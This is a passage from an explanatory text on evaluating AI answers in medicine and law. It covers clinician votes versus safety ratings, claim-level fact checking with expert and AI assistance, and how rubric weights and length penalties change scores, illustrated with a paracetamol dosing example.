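| Lower | 4.0% | 2.1% |

When clinicians gave the two answers different harmlessness scores, they voted for the one they rated safer 93% of the time. A halo effect may have contributed. In many of the other votes, the two answers had equal harmlessness scores, so the clinicians must have chosen on some other basis.

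The researchers report that winning answers were systematically longer, and they argue that surface features influenced votes slightly more than safety did. They predicted the votes first from length, clarity and completeness, and then from accuracy and harmlessness. On a measure of fit where 0 means no improvement over a model without these features, the first group scored 0.588 and the second 0.551. All the features together scored 0.731, so the two groups overlap considerably. The difference between 0.588 and 0.551 is too small to support the claim that style outweighed safety, and the grouping is too debatable, because completeness is also part of an answer's substance.

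The stronger argument for separate safety ratings is that a vote can't record that both answers are bad. On ECG questions, 89.9% of answers failed on accuracy or harmlessness. Even if failures were independent, about 80% of pairs would have two failing answers, and one of them would still win the vote. Elhassan and colleagues tried to correct the ranking by reversing votes where the clinician had rated the losing answer safer or more accurate. This reordered the models considerably, but it doesn't address pairs in which both answers fail.

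The medical and legal results are compatible. Yang and colleagues asked whether lawyers could rank documents correctly, which is possible even if none of the documents is good. A hospital choosing a system also needs to know how often the system's answers would harm someone, and it can learn this only from ratings of individual answers.

### Checking claims one by one

Two projects from 2023 shaped how people check text claim by claim. In FActScore, checkers split AI-written biographies into short statements, compared each one with Wikipedia, and reported the share that Wikipedia supported. LongEval's guidelines recommended that raters judge long summaries in small pieces instead of giving each summary one overall score.

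The share of supported claims doesn't measure how much each claim matters. The paracetamol answer would score 80%, although its one false claim is the most dangerous one it could have got wrong. A system can also raise its share by adding true statements that nobody needs. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), two of the researchers therefore labelled relevance separately when they checked 300 claims. They judged whether web pages and Wikipedia supported each claim, and then whether it would be relevant to the question if true. They couldn't see the labels from the automatic checker they were testing.

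Checking is fast if the evidence is at hand. In *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (2026), two trained checkers reviewed about 8,800 claims and actions from 20 records of AI systems researching a question on the web. With the web pages in front of them, they needed 10 to 20 seconds per item, or 25 to 50 hours per person. Their agreement was high, with a kappa of 0.83.

Claims that require knowledge of a whole field are much harder to check. For *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) recruited specialists with PhD-level training to check long AI-written research reports. Each specialist proposed questions on topics they had published on, and picked the three reports they felt most confident about. The researchers hid some sentences with known answers among those to be checked. Most of these contained a planted error, such as a misattributed citation or a conclusion that went beyond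 the evidence.

The specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden test sentences correctly. Four in five of these sentences were unsupported, so rejecting them all would have scored about 80%. The specialists evidently accepted many unsupported ones, even though they knew the subject, judged one sentence at a time, and had been warned about hidden tests that affected their pay. Splitting a text into claims therefore doesn't protect raters from a plausible falsehood if they can't find the evidence against it.

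Huang and colleagues then had an AI system check the same claims and give its evidence whenever it disagreed with the current label. The specialist compared the two arguments and decided whether to change the label. After four rounds with increasingly capable systems, accuracy on the hidden sentences reached 90.9%. This suggests that experts are better at weighing evidence than at finding it all themselves. However, the method also gives them another AI-written text to judge, so a well-written argument for the wrong label could cause new cue-driven errors.

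### How the items become a score

Most rubrics combine the items in a weighted sum. If $w_i$ is the number of points for item $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 when the rater marks the item as present and 0 otherwise, the score is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_i w_i m_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}$$

The denominator is the highest possible number of points. Faults have negative weights, so they reduce the score but not the maximum.

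The weights can bring style back in. Suppose a second answer to the paracetamol question is plain but correct, and includes the warning about cold remedies. An evaluator who wants to reward good presentation as well uses this list:

| Item | Points | Polished answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One or two 500 mg tablets per dose | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| At least four hours between doses | 2 | 2 | 2 |
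| No more than eight tablets in 24 hours | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Warning about other medicines with paracetamol | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Advice on taking it with food | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Clear headings | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Friendly tone | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| **Total** | **18** | **12** | **10** |

The polished answer wins even though it gives a dangerous daily limit and every item is scored correctly. Without the items for headings and tone, it would lose, with 6 points to the other answer's 10. Real rubrics contain such items too. The legal rubrics awarded points for structure and style as well as substance, so a lawyer could apply them perfectly and still reward presentation.

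Other ways of combining the items give different results:

| Rule | Polished answer | Plain answer |
|---|---|---|
| Add up the points | 67% | 56% |
| Deduct 5 points for a limit above eight tablets | 39% | 56% |
| Give zero for any dangerous error | 0% | 56% |
| Require every item | Fail | Fail |

Zhao and colleagues use the zero rule for safety-critical errors. Evaluations often require every item when one missed step can ruin the result. *InclusionMed* (2026) describes PhysicianBench, a medical test that counts a case as a success only if the system passes every checkpoint. This prevents good presentation from compensating for an error, but it can fail an answer for a missing heading. *ClinConsensus* sets a lower threshold, giving no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria.

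Nobody can derive the right weights from the answers alone. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical test, criticises HealthBench for weighting some items above others without a transparent reason. Evaluators can at least report substance and style as separate totals and check whether the ranking changes under other reasonable weights.

Longer answers can also score higher when no criterion mentions length, because they have more chances to meet a criterion. The evidence for this comes from automatic judges. Zhao and colleagues asked two language models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same medical cases. The median answer from one model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, grew from about 500 characters to 1,900. Both models' scores rose as their answers got longer.

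*Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) shows that extra words alone may not raise a score. Longer answers to the same question tended to score higher with all six automatic judges. But the wordier of two model families averaged about 520 characters per answer and scored 0.868 overall, while the other averaged about 230 and scored 0.875. Extra length seems to have raised scores only when the added text covered more of the criteria. A model asked for more detail will usually add content, but a wordy model may just use more words to say the same thing.

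The developers of HealthBench Professional, a version of the test for questions from clinicians, subtract points for length. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

$$s_{\text{len}} = s - c\,(\ell - 2000)$$

Here $s$ is the original score between 0 and 1, $\ell$ is the length in characters, and $c$ is 0.0000294. The formula therefore subtracts 2.94 points out of 100 for every 1,000 characters beyond the first 2,000. With an automatic judge, Claude Opus 5's score fell from 67.9 to 57.8, which implies an average answer of about 5,500 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged about 3,100 characters, and its score fell from roughly 62 to 59.1, which put it ahead of Claude Opus 5.

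The deduction for length is the same whether or not the extra text is useful, but useful text can earn the points back. In the paracetamol example, a 90-character warning about cold remedies would lower the score by about a quarter of a point out of 100 and raise it by almost 17. With 3 of the 18 points set aside for tone, a friendly opening of the same length would have the same effect on the score.
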